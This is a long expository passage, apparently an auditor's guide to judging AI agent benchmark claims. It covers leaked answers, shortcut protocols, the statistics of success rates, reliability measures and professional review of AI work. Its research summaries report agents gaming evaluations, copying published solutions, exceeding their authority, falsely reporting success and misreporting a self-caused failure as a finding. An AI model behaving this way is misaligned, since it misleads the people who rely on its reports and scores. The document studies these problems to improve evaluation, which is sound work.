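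The difference between GOLD and CLEAN measures the total effect of making the correct answer available. Some of that effect could come simply from having an extra document, which might change how the model searches or reads. GOLD and SHAM both have an extra document, so the difference between them shows whether the score depends on that document's answer being correct.

Luo and Peng used 135 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. Each model answered them through four interfaces, which makes 540 attempts per condition.

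| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD − CLEAN | GOLD − SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 points | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 points | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 points | 19.1 points |

All three models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher when the planted answer was correct than when it was wrong (SHAM). Part of that gap comes from the wrong answers lowering scores, since the models scored 7 to 8 points lower under SHAM than with no planted answer (CLEAN). The gain over CLEAN, 11.3 to 18.0 points, is therefore a better estimate of how much a leaked answer inflates a score.

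Leaks can also hide differences between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points under CLEAN, but the two scored almost the same under GOLD.

Searching trajectories for suspicious pages won't always reveal the problem. Luo and Peng tried a simple detector that looks for a single source matching both the question and the model's answer. It worked well when one source contained everything, but did worse than guessing when they split the planted answer across two sources. Scores still followed the planted answer after the split, by 11.8 and 14.6 points in the two models tested.

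The models are small and old, and the questions come from one dataset. Because Luo and Peng planted the answers themselves, their results show how much a leak can matter, but not how often leaks occur.

### When the test allows a shortcut

Leaked answers are one of several ways to score without the intended ability. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider a test's whole protocol, including what the agent can see and change, what feedback it gets, and how its work is scored. A protocol is valid if the agent cannot succeed without the ability the test is meant to measure. This corresponds to one half of task validity, applied to the entire set-up.

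To show that a score is misleading, they require evidence that a shortcut existed, that it affected the result, and that the grader gave credit for it. Where they also have a score for the same task without the shortcut, they calculate the inflation:

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

An AI judge examined 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks. The share with a supported problem ranged from 0% on five sets of tasks to 67.0% on Frontier Science, a set of research problems. There, agents mostly found the paper a research problem came from and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the source paper scored 0.850 on average, compared with 0.403 for the others.

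The second-highest rate, 66.7% on AutoLab, is the share of 36 engineering tasks in which a shortcut was available, whether or not the agent took it. In several of those tasks, the agent ignored the shortcut and did the work properly. Five of the other rates come from trajectories that Shao and colleagues selected because they looked suspicious, so these rates do not describe the benchmarks as a whole. The judge also missed 9 of 38 copied solutions in a hand-labelled sample.

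A protocol can inflate a score without any effort from the agent. On one summarising task, the agent read a chapter and stopped without writing anything, but the grader gave the empty submission full marks.

A faulty protocol can also lower a score. One AutoLab task has contradictory entries in a configuration file, which can force a score of zero however well the agent performs. Cao and colleagues found a similar fault in τ-bench. A simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that could not be cancelled. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered a new booking that the policy allowed. The customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the booking. The benchmark awarded full marks because the database was unchanged, and would have awarded zero if the agent had been able to make the booking.

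Researchers call it evaluation gaming when an agent raises its score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) includes examples of an agent that solved code-reproduction tasks without reproducing the code. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve published scientific models and found severe gaming in 5 of 12 pilot tasks. They note that gaming need not involve intent to deceive, because the original research code often had no clear metric or fixed test data.

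For the main study, Zhong and colleagues repaired the tasks, kept the test data away from the agents and had a separate system calculate the scores. Their AI auditors had recognised every known case from the pilot, but this time they flagged no runs by any of the four agents. The comparison can't show which of the three changes were responsible, but an auditor can ask a vendor for all three.

### Does the route matter if the result is right?

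One can reasonably argue for judging an agent only by its result. The customer has the refund, and a test that checks only the end state leaves the agent free to find a better method than the one its designers had in mind. Some rules exist to help people avoid mistakes that a capable model rarely makes. Sharma and colleagues describe agents that did simple arithmetic themselves although their instructions required a calculator tool, and they ask whether this is a fault when the answer is right.

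Rule checkers also make mistakes. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) used a program to enforce written security policies on agents in AgentDojo. Of 71 successful runs with a call that the program would have blocked, 26 involved a change that the user had requested. Counting all 71 as corrupt would penalise agents for doing what users asked.

The same reasoning applies to answers the agent looks up. An employee who finds the solution in the company's files has not cheated. If the shop's live system contains notes that settle new requests, reading them is part of the work.

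The main argument against counting every correct result as success is that a correct result can depend on luck. Suppose one refund request in a hundred comes from an impostor, but the vendor's test includes no impostors. An agent that never checks identities can then score as well as one that always does. Over 10,000 live requests, the agent that never checks would face about 100 impostors and might pay them all.

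Checking only the final database can miss an agent's mistakes, partly because the test includes too few impostors. If the vendor added enough of them, the mistakes would show up in the database, and the auditor would have less need to inspect the steps the agent took. But a test can't include every situation that a policy guards against, particularly when people are actively looking for weaknesses. Some harms also never reach the database, such as telling a customer the wrong departure time.

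The stronger position is that how a system reaches a result matters when it affects people directly or predicts what will happen in cases the test left out. An auditor should make a rule part of the success criterion if the claim or the law requires it, if breaking it can harm someone even when the end state is correct, if it protects against rare or hostile cases missing from the sample, or if it comes before an action that is hard to undo. The shop's identity check meets all four conditions. A rule about message format usually meets none, and the auditor can report violations separately.

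The rules must be set before anyone scores the attempts, and it must be possible to complete each task without breaking them. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether tasks could be completed within the agent's authority by running eight models four times each on 648 tasks. At least one attempt did so for 86% of the 644 tasks that could be analysed. No model completed another 54, which suggests that those were too hard. Models completed the remaining 35 only by overstepping their authority, and an auditor should check such tasks for a faulty rule before blaming the agent.

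A correct result reached through a shortcut counts as success only if the agent will have the same help after deployment. If the staff notes exist only in the vendor's test database, the auditor should remove them and run the 500 requests again. If the score then drops from 90% to 75%, the shop should plan on 75%.

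## How many attempts are needed, and what does an average hide?

Suppose an auditor removes the staff notes, agrees on a success criterion with the shop and the vendor, and runs the refund agent once on each of 400 new requests. The agent handles 348 correctly, or 87%, but the vendor claimed 90%. Either the claim is too high, or the auditor happened to draw an unusually hard set of requests.

A 95% interval shows how much of the gap chance could explain. For a success rate p measured on n unrelated attempts, the usual approximation is

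p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If auditors used this formula on many samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. For 348 out of 400, the interval runs from 83.7% to 90.3%. It includes 90%, so the test does not refute the claim. If the auditor instead tests 1,600 requests and the agent handles 1,392 correctly, the rate is again 87%, but the interval shrinks to 85.4–88.6%. This range excludes 90%, so the test refutes the claim. Halving an interval's width takes four times as many attempts.

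The smaller test's result is borderline. The Wilson interval, another common formula that works better for rates near 0% or 100%, gives 83.3% to 89.9% for the same 348 successes and just excludes 90%. An auditor who chooses the formula after seeing the result can therefore pick the one that gives the verdict they want.

### Refuting a claim and confirming it

Failing to refute a claim does not confirm it. The interval from 83.7% to 90.3% is compatible with a true rate of 90%, but also with 85%. A very small test can hardly refute anything because its interval is so wide. If the agent gets 17 of 20 requests right, the interval runs from 69% to 100%.

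The auditor can confirm that the agent succeeds more than 90% of the time only if the whole interval lies above 90%, which takes at least 371 successes in 400 attempts. An agent with a true rate of exactly 90% would almost always fail that test, however many attempts the auditor ran. The parties can avoid this by agreeing on a margin. If they accept anything above 87%, 360 successes in 400 are just enough to confirm the claim, with an interval from 87.1% to 92.9%.

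Before the test, the auditor should write down the claimed rate p₀, the lower rate p₁ that would matter to the shop, and the acceptable risk of a wrong verdict. A standard formula then gives the number of attempts:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of rejecting a true claim at 5% in a two-sided test. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting an agent whose true rate is p₁. For a claim of 90%, the formula gives these numbers:

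| True rate the shop wants to detect | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 90 |
| 85% | about 320 |
| 87% | about 840 |
| 89% | about 7,200 |

With 400 attempts, the auditor would probably have noticed a true rate of 85%, but had only about an even chance of noticing 87%. The number of attempts also has to stay fixed. If the auditor checks the interval after every 50 requests and stops as soon as it excludes 90%, true claims will fail the audit far more than 5% of the time.

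### When there are no failures

The shop can tolerate almost no errors of some kinds. Suppose 300 test customers pretend to be someone else and the agent pays none of them. The first formula gives a success rate of 100%, plus or minus zero. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that an estimated error of zero doesn't mean the true success rate is 100%.

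The rule of three gives an upper limit on an agent's failure rate when an audit finds no failures. If the failure rate is f, the chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n. No failures in 300 attempts therefore support a failure rate below about 1%. To support a rate below one in a thousand, the auditor needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A single failure in 300 attempts raises the upper limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

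The rule covers only the kind of attempt the auditor tested. If all 300 impostors gave a wrong postcode, their failure shows little about whether an impostor who had stolen the customer's password would succeed.

### Why 400 attempts can be worth 210

These formulas assume that attempts are unrelated. Requests about the same product, or from the same customer, tend to succeed or fail together, so each extra one adds less information. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

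design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how similar results are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 400 requests come in groups of four and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so they carry as much information as about 210 unrelated requests. The interval around 87% widens from ±3.3 to ±4.5 percentage points.

Repeating the same request also creates groups. If the auditor runs M tasks N times each, Milletarì and Kundu show that

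variance of the average = B / M + W / (M × N)

where B is the variance of true success rates between tasks and W is the average variance of a single attempt on a given task. More repeats reduce only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, treating all 400 attempts as unrelated gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure was 7.3 points, so the 400 attempts were worth about 47 unrelated ones. Even with unlimited repeats, the error would have stayed at about 7.1 points.

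Whether this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on statistics for AI evaluation in February 2026. Its summary, *New Report*, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" (performance on a fixed set of questions) from "generalized accuracy" (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Only generalized accuracy matters to the shop, because next month's customers won't send the same 400 requests.

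NIST also tested a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. With data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method usually gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging, but it relies on more assumptions. NIST's broader draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was open for comment until the end of March.

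Repeats are still useful, because a single run can mislead. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two sets of agent software and two settings for randomness. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models' "temperature" to zero, which should in theory make them choose the same words every time, did not remove the variation. A vendor could therefore report an improvement of two or three points that came only from a lucky run. The models were fairly small and are now old, so current models may vary by a different amount.

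### Same average, different reliability

Repeats also reveal whether an agent fails occasionally on everything or always on the same things. Two measures describe this. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The first is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and the second is the chance that all k succeed. Auditors calculate either measure for each task and then average over tasks. The order matters, as three imaginary agents with the same average show:

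| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | nearly 100% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 80% of the time on the rest | 90% | nearly 100% | 58% |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, and never on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

For a given average, pass^k is lowest when every task is equally likely to fail. The third agent may suit the shop best, because staff can take over the type of request it always fails on, whereas nobody can predict which request the first agent will fail on next.

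To estimate pass^k for a task, the auditor divides the number of ways to choose k of the successful attempts by the number of ways to choose k of all the attempts. With 6 successes in 8 attempts, the estimated pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Squaring the observed 75% success rate gives 56%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, adds that the result predicts future attempts only if they are independent and the agent's set-up stays the same.

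Several recent benchmarks report both an average and pass^k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran financial-auditing tasks eight times, and *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) ran simulated aircraft emergencies three times.

| Benchmark | Model | Average success | Success in every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* (20 attempts) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
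| | GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* (8 attempts) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| | GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% |
| | Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| *AeroCopilotBench* (3 attempts) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% |
| | Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% |

On the business tasks, GPT-5.4 beats GPT-6 Astra on average but is far less consistent. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only 0.03% of them. It actually does this on 47.5% of tasks, which means it can do nearly half of them dependably and struggles with others.

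An inconsistent agent often has the knowledge it needs. When a model omitted a required step in an aircraft emergency, *AeroCopilotBench* checked whether the same model had carried out that step in another run of the same task. The model had done so for 44% to 89% of the omitted steps, depending on which model was tested.

Estimating pass^k reliably takes enough tasks as well as enough attempts. In one *Bank-World* setting, an Opus model succeeded in all eight attempts on 6 of 25 tasks. That gives a pass^8 of 24%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 11% to 43%.

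An average can also hide tasks on which a new version of an agent does worse than the old one. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on business tasks. On banking support, its average rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, yet its success rate fell on 28 of 104 tasks. Some of those drops were probably noise, but a shop that installs a version with a higher average should check whether it does worse on the types of request the shop relies on most.

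### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the consistency of 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions were divided into 136 groups, each containing one question and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, their average dropped to 86%.

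The drop comes mainly from the variants. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 95.6% on one try and 93.8% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, but 80.5% when it had to do this for every variant in a group. Failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others, so each additional variant gave the model another chance to fail. Scoring whole groups also magnifies small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on whole groups.

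A buyer can't use the 86% to estimate how often models fail at everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. The figure also isn't evidence that people are more consistent. Individual people, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. Nobody tested them on the variants, but if their errors were independent, they would get all four questions in a group right only about 68% of the time, even with one try at each.

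### Is reliability improving?

Consistency is one part of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed three more from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*: robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning how often an agent breaks constraints and how much harm results. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the general assistant benchmark GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answers other researchers had verified. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

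Over those two years, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Most models still performed well when tools broke, but many did worse when instructions were reworded. Newer models' confidence estimates matched their average accuracy more closely, but on GAIA the estimates were not noticeably better at distinguishing successes from failures.

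The result depends partly on the definition of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues measured outcome consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from never completing a task to completing it half the time therefore drops from 1 to 0. They intended this, because they wanted measures that don't simply repeat accuracy, but a buyer would still prefer the improved agent.

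The study also used only two benchmarks, and stronger models have come out since. The newer models' results are mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra's score barely fell when it had to answer the same easy question four times (from 97.8% to 97.5%), but GPT-6 Astra was less consistent on financial audits than the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Which measure a buyer needs

The average success rate is enough for a shop that handles each request once, if each mistake costs about the same to correct. With 1,000 requests a month and a 90% success rate, the shop can expect about 100 mistakes a month.

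Pass@k is the right measure for a programmer who asks an agent for several patches and keeps one that works. It is only useful when there is an easy and reliable way to tell which attempt succeeded. It doesn't suit a refund agent, which can't try eight times and keep the best result because any wrong payment will already have left the account.

A company that runs the same job unattended every night needs pass^k, where k is the number of nights the job must run without a failure. Anyone who has promised equal treatment needs it too, because an inconsistent agent may approve one customer's refund and decline an identical request from another. Rabanser and colleagues argue that more autonomous agents should have to be more reliable. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can still help a person who reviews its work, but may be unacceptable if its output takes effect without review.

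### When some errors cost more than others

All these measures count every failure equally. Suppose two refund agents each get 900 of 1,000 requests right. The first wrongly declines 80 requests and wrongly pays 20, while the second wrongly declines 20 and wrongly pays 80. If a wrong refusal costs the shop $10 in staff time and a wrong payment costs $60, the first agent's errors cost $2,000 and the second's $5,000. The auditor should report the two kinds of error separately so each shop can apply its own costs.

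Average costs are less useful when a rare error can be disastrous. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this as common for agents, whose failures are mostly benign but occasionally catastrophic. A sample of 400 may well contain no catastrophic failures, which makes the average cost look low. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for a similar reason, since an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time could cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. The shop can set a separate limit for such errors and use the rule of three to work out how many attempts are needed to support that limit.

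### Rare cases and false alarms

The two kinds of error matter most for systems that search for something rare. Suppose a vendor sells the shop a "95% accurate" fraud detector, which flags 95% of fraudulent refund requests and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The chance that an alert is correct depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are fraudulent. The table shows the results for 100,000 requests.

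| Share of requests that are fraudulent | Fraudulent requests flagged | Honest requests flagged | All alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 14,000 | 68% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 5,900 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 | 1.9% |

The detector works equally well in all three rows, but at a base rate of 1%, five out of six alerts are for honest requests. A vendor that tests its detector on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest requests will find that 95% of alerts are correct, but that figure will not hold in any ordinary shop. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because at a base rate of 1%, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

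A detector can be worth buying even if most of its alerts are false. If checking an alert costs $5 and each fraud caught saves $60, then at a base rate of 1% the shop spends $29,500 to save $57,000. At 0.1% it spends $25,450 to save $5,700. If the shop automatically refuses every flagged request, it turns away nearly 5,000 honest customers at either base rate.

Small random samples contain too few frauds to test a detector, just as they contain too few false reports of success to test a judge. At a base rate of 1%, estimating a catch rate of 95% to within four points takes about 114 frauds, or 11,400 randomly chosen requests. An auditor needs fewer requests if they sample known frauds and honest requests separately, measure the detector's error rate on each, and combine the two rates with the shop's own base rate.

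## Does work that passes a benchmark meet professional standards?

A test can measure an agent's success rate precisely and still apply a lower standard than the people who use the work. A code change can pass every test and be too messy for the project to accept, and a report can contain the right figures but miss the main finding. In 2026, several groups had professionals judge AI systems' work as they would judge a colleague's. The professionals would have sent back much of the work that had passed automated checks, and even the newest models often fell short of what an employer would accept. The measured gap depends on what each test counts as success.

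### Code that passes the tests but not the review

The maintainers of an open-source software project decide whether to merge proposed changes into its official code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 patches that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, and published the results in March 2026. Two maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the models' scores on those 95 were close to their scores on the full set.

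The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI models. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. They could not run the project's automated checks, so METR told them the patches had already passed a set of tests. They also had to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any. This second exception made it easier for AI-written patches to be accepted.

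Reviewers disagree with each other, so a rejection may show only that one maintainer is strict. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore reports each model's acceptance rate as a share of that baseline:

adjusted merge rate = share of patches the maintainers accept / 0.68

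A model scores 50% if maintainers accept 34% of its patches. The automated score needs no such adjustment because all the human-written changes pass the tests.

The adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged 23% of all attempts, or 34% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that pass the tests.

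Some rejected patches passed the tests but did not fix the reported fault, or contained bugs. Others fixed the fault but broke something else. A third group worked but was badly written, for example long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. The proportions varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional faults in the patches that passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

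These reasons will not matter equally to every buyer. A shop that needs a quick repair to its refund software may accept clumsy code, but not a repair that breaks the payment page. But fussiness over details can't explain the whole gap. METR also applied a lower standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human-written changes met this standard, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their automated scores.

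### How firm the 24 points are

The standard error of 2.7 doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which was calculated from 47 changes. The 95% Wilson interval for that baseline runs from about 54% to 80%. Dividing by the ends of that interval instead of by 68% would give a gap of about 15 to 29 points, so the gap's existence is much more certain than its size.

The gap also varied by project. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx, and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so the difference may come from the reviewers as much as from the code.

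METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It had some evidence for this, as maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But METR did not choose those patches at random, and OpenAI has found many tests in this benchmark that are too strict. If maintainers would have merged one failed patch in ten, the gap would shrink to about 18 points.

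METR lists several limits of its own:

- The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas programmers usually revise a change after a reviewer comments on it. The human-written changes had already been through that process, so the study is not a fair contest between people and AI.
- Reviewers worked without the project's automated checks, on old issues. They may have recognised some of the human-written changes, which would have raised the baseline and widened the gap.
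- The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025.

The human-written changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines, so the study offers little evidence about large pieces of software. METR found weak signs that the gap was growing, by 9.6 points a year. The estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

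FrontierCode 2.0, a similar test that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. The tasks are different from METR's, so the score doesn't show how much models have improved in a year. But it suggests that a maintainer's approval is still hard to get, even for a model far stronger than any METR tested.

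### Tasks from a research group's own staff

Software has an unusually clear professional standard, because a maintainer either merges a change or doesn't. Most office work has no equivalent, so the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work and judged the results by the same standard it uses for those employees.

In February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some of his tasks to the best agents then available. The agents failed at all of them, although he expected this to change before the end of the decade. Epoch AI recommended choosing tasks that people do regularly and checking repeatedly how much AI improves at them.

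*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version from October. According to Mantell and Stewart, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

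The rubric lists the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work, and a score of 100% means Epoch could safely automate the task. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work had an employee submitted it. The 65% average therefore does not reflect a mix of perfect and failed tasks, which would have let Epoch hand over the ones the models completed perfectly.

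A score of 65% also doesn't mean that the models have done 65% of the work, because the points they miss may be the harder ones. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the tested models' abilities. A colleague who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, even if the work satisfied most of the rubric's other items.

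In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, which is the kind of work most benchmarks test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use.

Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart from Epoch's test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one in one try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing tasks that a model can do keeps the test difficult, but it also makes the score a poor measure of how much of Epoch's work AI can take over. If the chart task had stayed in with a score of 100%, the leaders' average would have been about 68% instead of 65%, and they would have completed one task instead of none.

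Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

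The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias, like agents' false reports of success, is a reason for buyers not to let a model judge whether its own work meets the standard.

Epoch's results come from a small number of tasks at one research organisation, and other employers may be easier to satisfy. The test is also stricter than most people need, since Epoch's polling shows that people who use AI at work mostly use it for part of a task. An employee who wants a first draft can benefit from one that meets 82% of the standard, but someone still has to find the missing 18% without any indication in the draft of where it is.

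### Broader tests of paid work

Other tests cover more occupations, and their headline scores are hard to compare because each defines success differently.

The Remote Labor Index uses whole projects from freelancing platforms, including the client's original brief and the work a freelancer delivered. People compare the AI system's deliverable with the freelancer's. In an early result that is still cited but out of date, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes later results and explains why people still do the grading. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a faked 3D image. To catch it, a grader had to open the project in 3D software and inspect the shapes, which an AI judge won't do if it can't operate the software reliably.

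The same problem limits GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. The Center notes that GDPval's automated grader agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which also draws on professional work, reports that the best overall agent in June 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex running on GPT-5.5, passed 26.2% of tasks. The public can submit new tasks, so the collection will keep growing as agents improve. A later model's score may therefore come from different, harder tasks, and a buyer who compares it with the 26.2% could underestimate the progress.

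The research firm SemiAnalysis released the GDPx test in November. Its 206 tasks cover fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology, and 14 specialised companies helped to write them (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%.

Two scoring rules lower these figures. Legal and financial tasks are all-or-nothing by default, so a model that gets nine of ten points right in a contract review scores zero. Refusals also count as failures, which affects cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems act as intended), where safety filters sometimes block a model from attempting a task. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit, and they consider either version defensible. A laboratory that wants help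 with biology needs the original ranking, since a refused task is still undone, while someone who wants to know what the model is able to do needs the second.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the scoring. Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. For GDPx, they prefer fields where the most powerful models will be most valuable, and they leave out government and real estate. They also advertise the test as difficult, and the best model scored only 12% on the day the test was released. These choices make GDPx good for distinguishing between the strongest models, but its scores are weak evidence of what share of ordinary professional work AI can do.

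The results for two current models show how much the definition of success matters.

| Test | What the score counts | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's staff tasks | Average share of the employee standard met | 82% | 65% |
| Epoch's staff tasks | Tasks that fully met the employee standard | None | None |
| GDPx | Average over 11 fields, with no partial credit in law and finance | 16.4% | 19.3% |

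A vendor could accurately describe Fable 5.2 as meeting 82% of a professional standard even though it completed none of the tasks. A claim that a system "performs at a professional level" is therefore too vague to audit until the vendor says whether the score includes partial credit, who judged the work, and what the judges compared it with.

### Whether benchmarks at least rank systems correctly

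A benchmark may still rank systems correctly when its scores misrepresent how well they perform. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a new book on benchmarks, defends them for this reason. But he considers them fundamentally broken, though fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The article describes how a neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, in 2012 and started the boom in deep learning. Researchers could tell from the ranking alone which approach to pursue, whether or not the winner would be as accurate on other images.

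As with grader errors, a benchmark's ranking is sure to hold only if professionals reject the same share of each system's passing work. Suppose two models pass 60% and 50% of a benchmark's tasks, but maintainers reject half of the first model's passing patches and only 30% of the second's. Maintainers would then accept patches for 30% of the tasks from the first model and 35% from the second, so a buyer who followed the benchmark would choose the wrong model.

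METR's data may contain a case of this. For each model, METR estimated the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. It made one estimate using the automated verdicts and another using the maintainers'.

| Model | Reviewed patches that passed the tests | Task length by automated verdicts | Task length by maintainers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
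| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first under both methods, but the order of the three models in the middle reverses, and GPT-5 drops to the level of the oldest model. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, so the reversal could partly be noise. But GPT-5's drop is consistent with the maintainers' complaints about the quality of its code.

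The November results are similarly mixed. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two models on both Epoch's benchmark index and GDPx, so the index correctly predicted the leading pair. It could not show which of the two to use. Fable scores 17 points higher on Epoch's staff tasks, while Astra scores about 3 points higher on GDPx.

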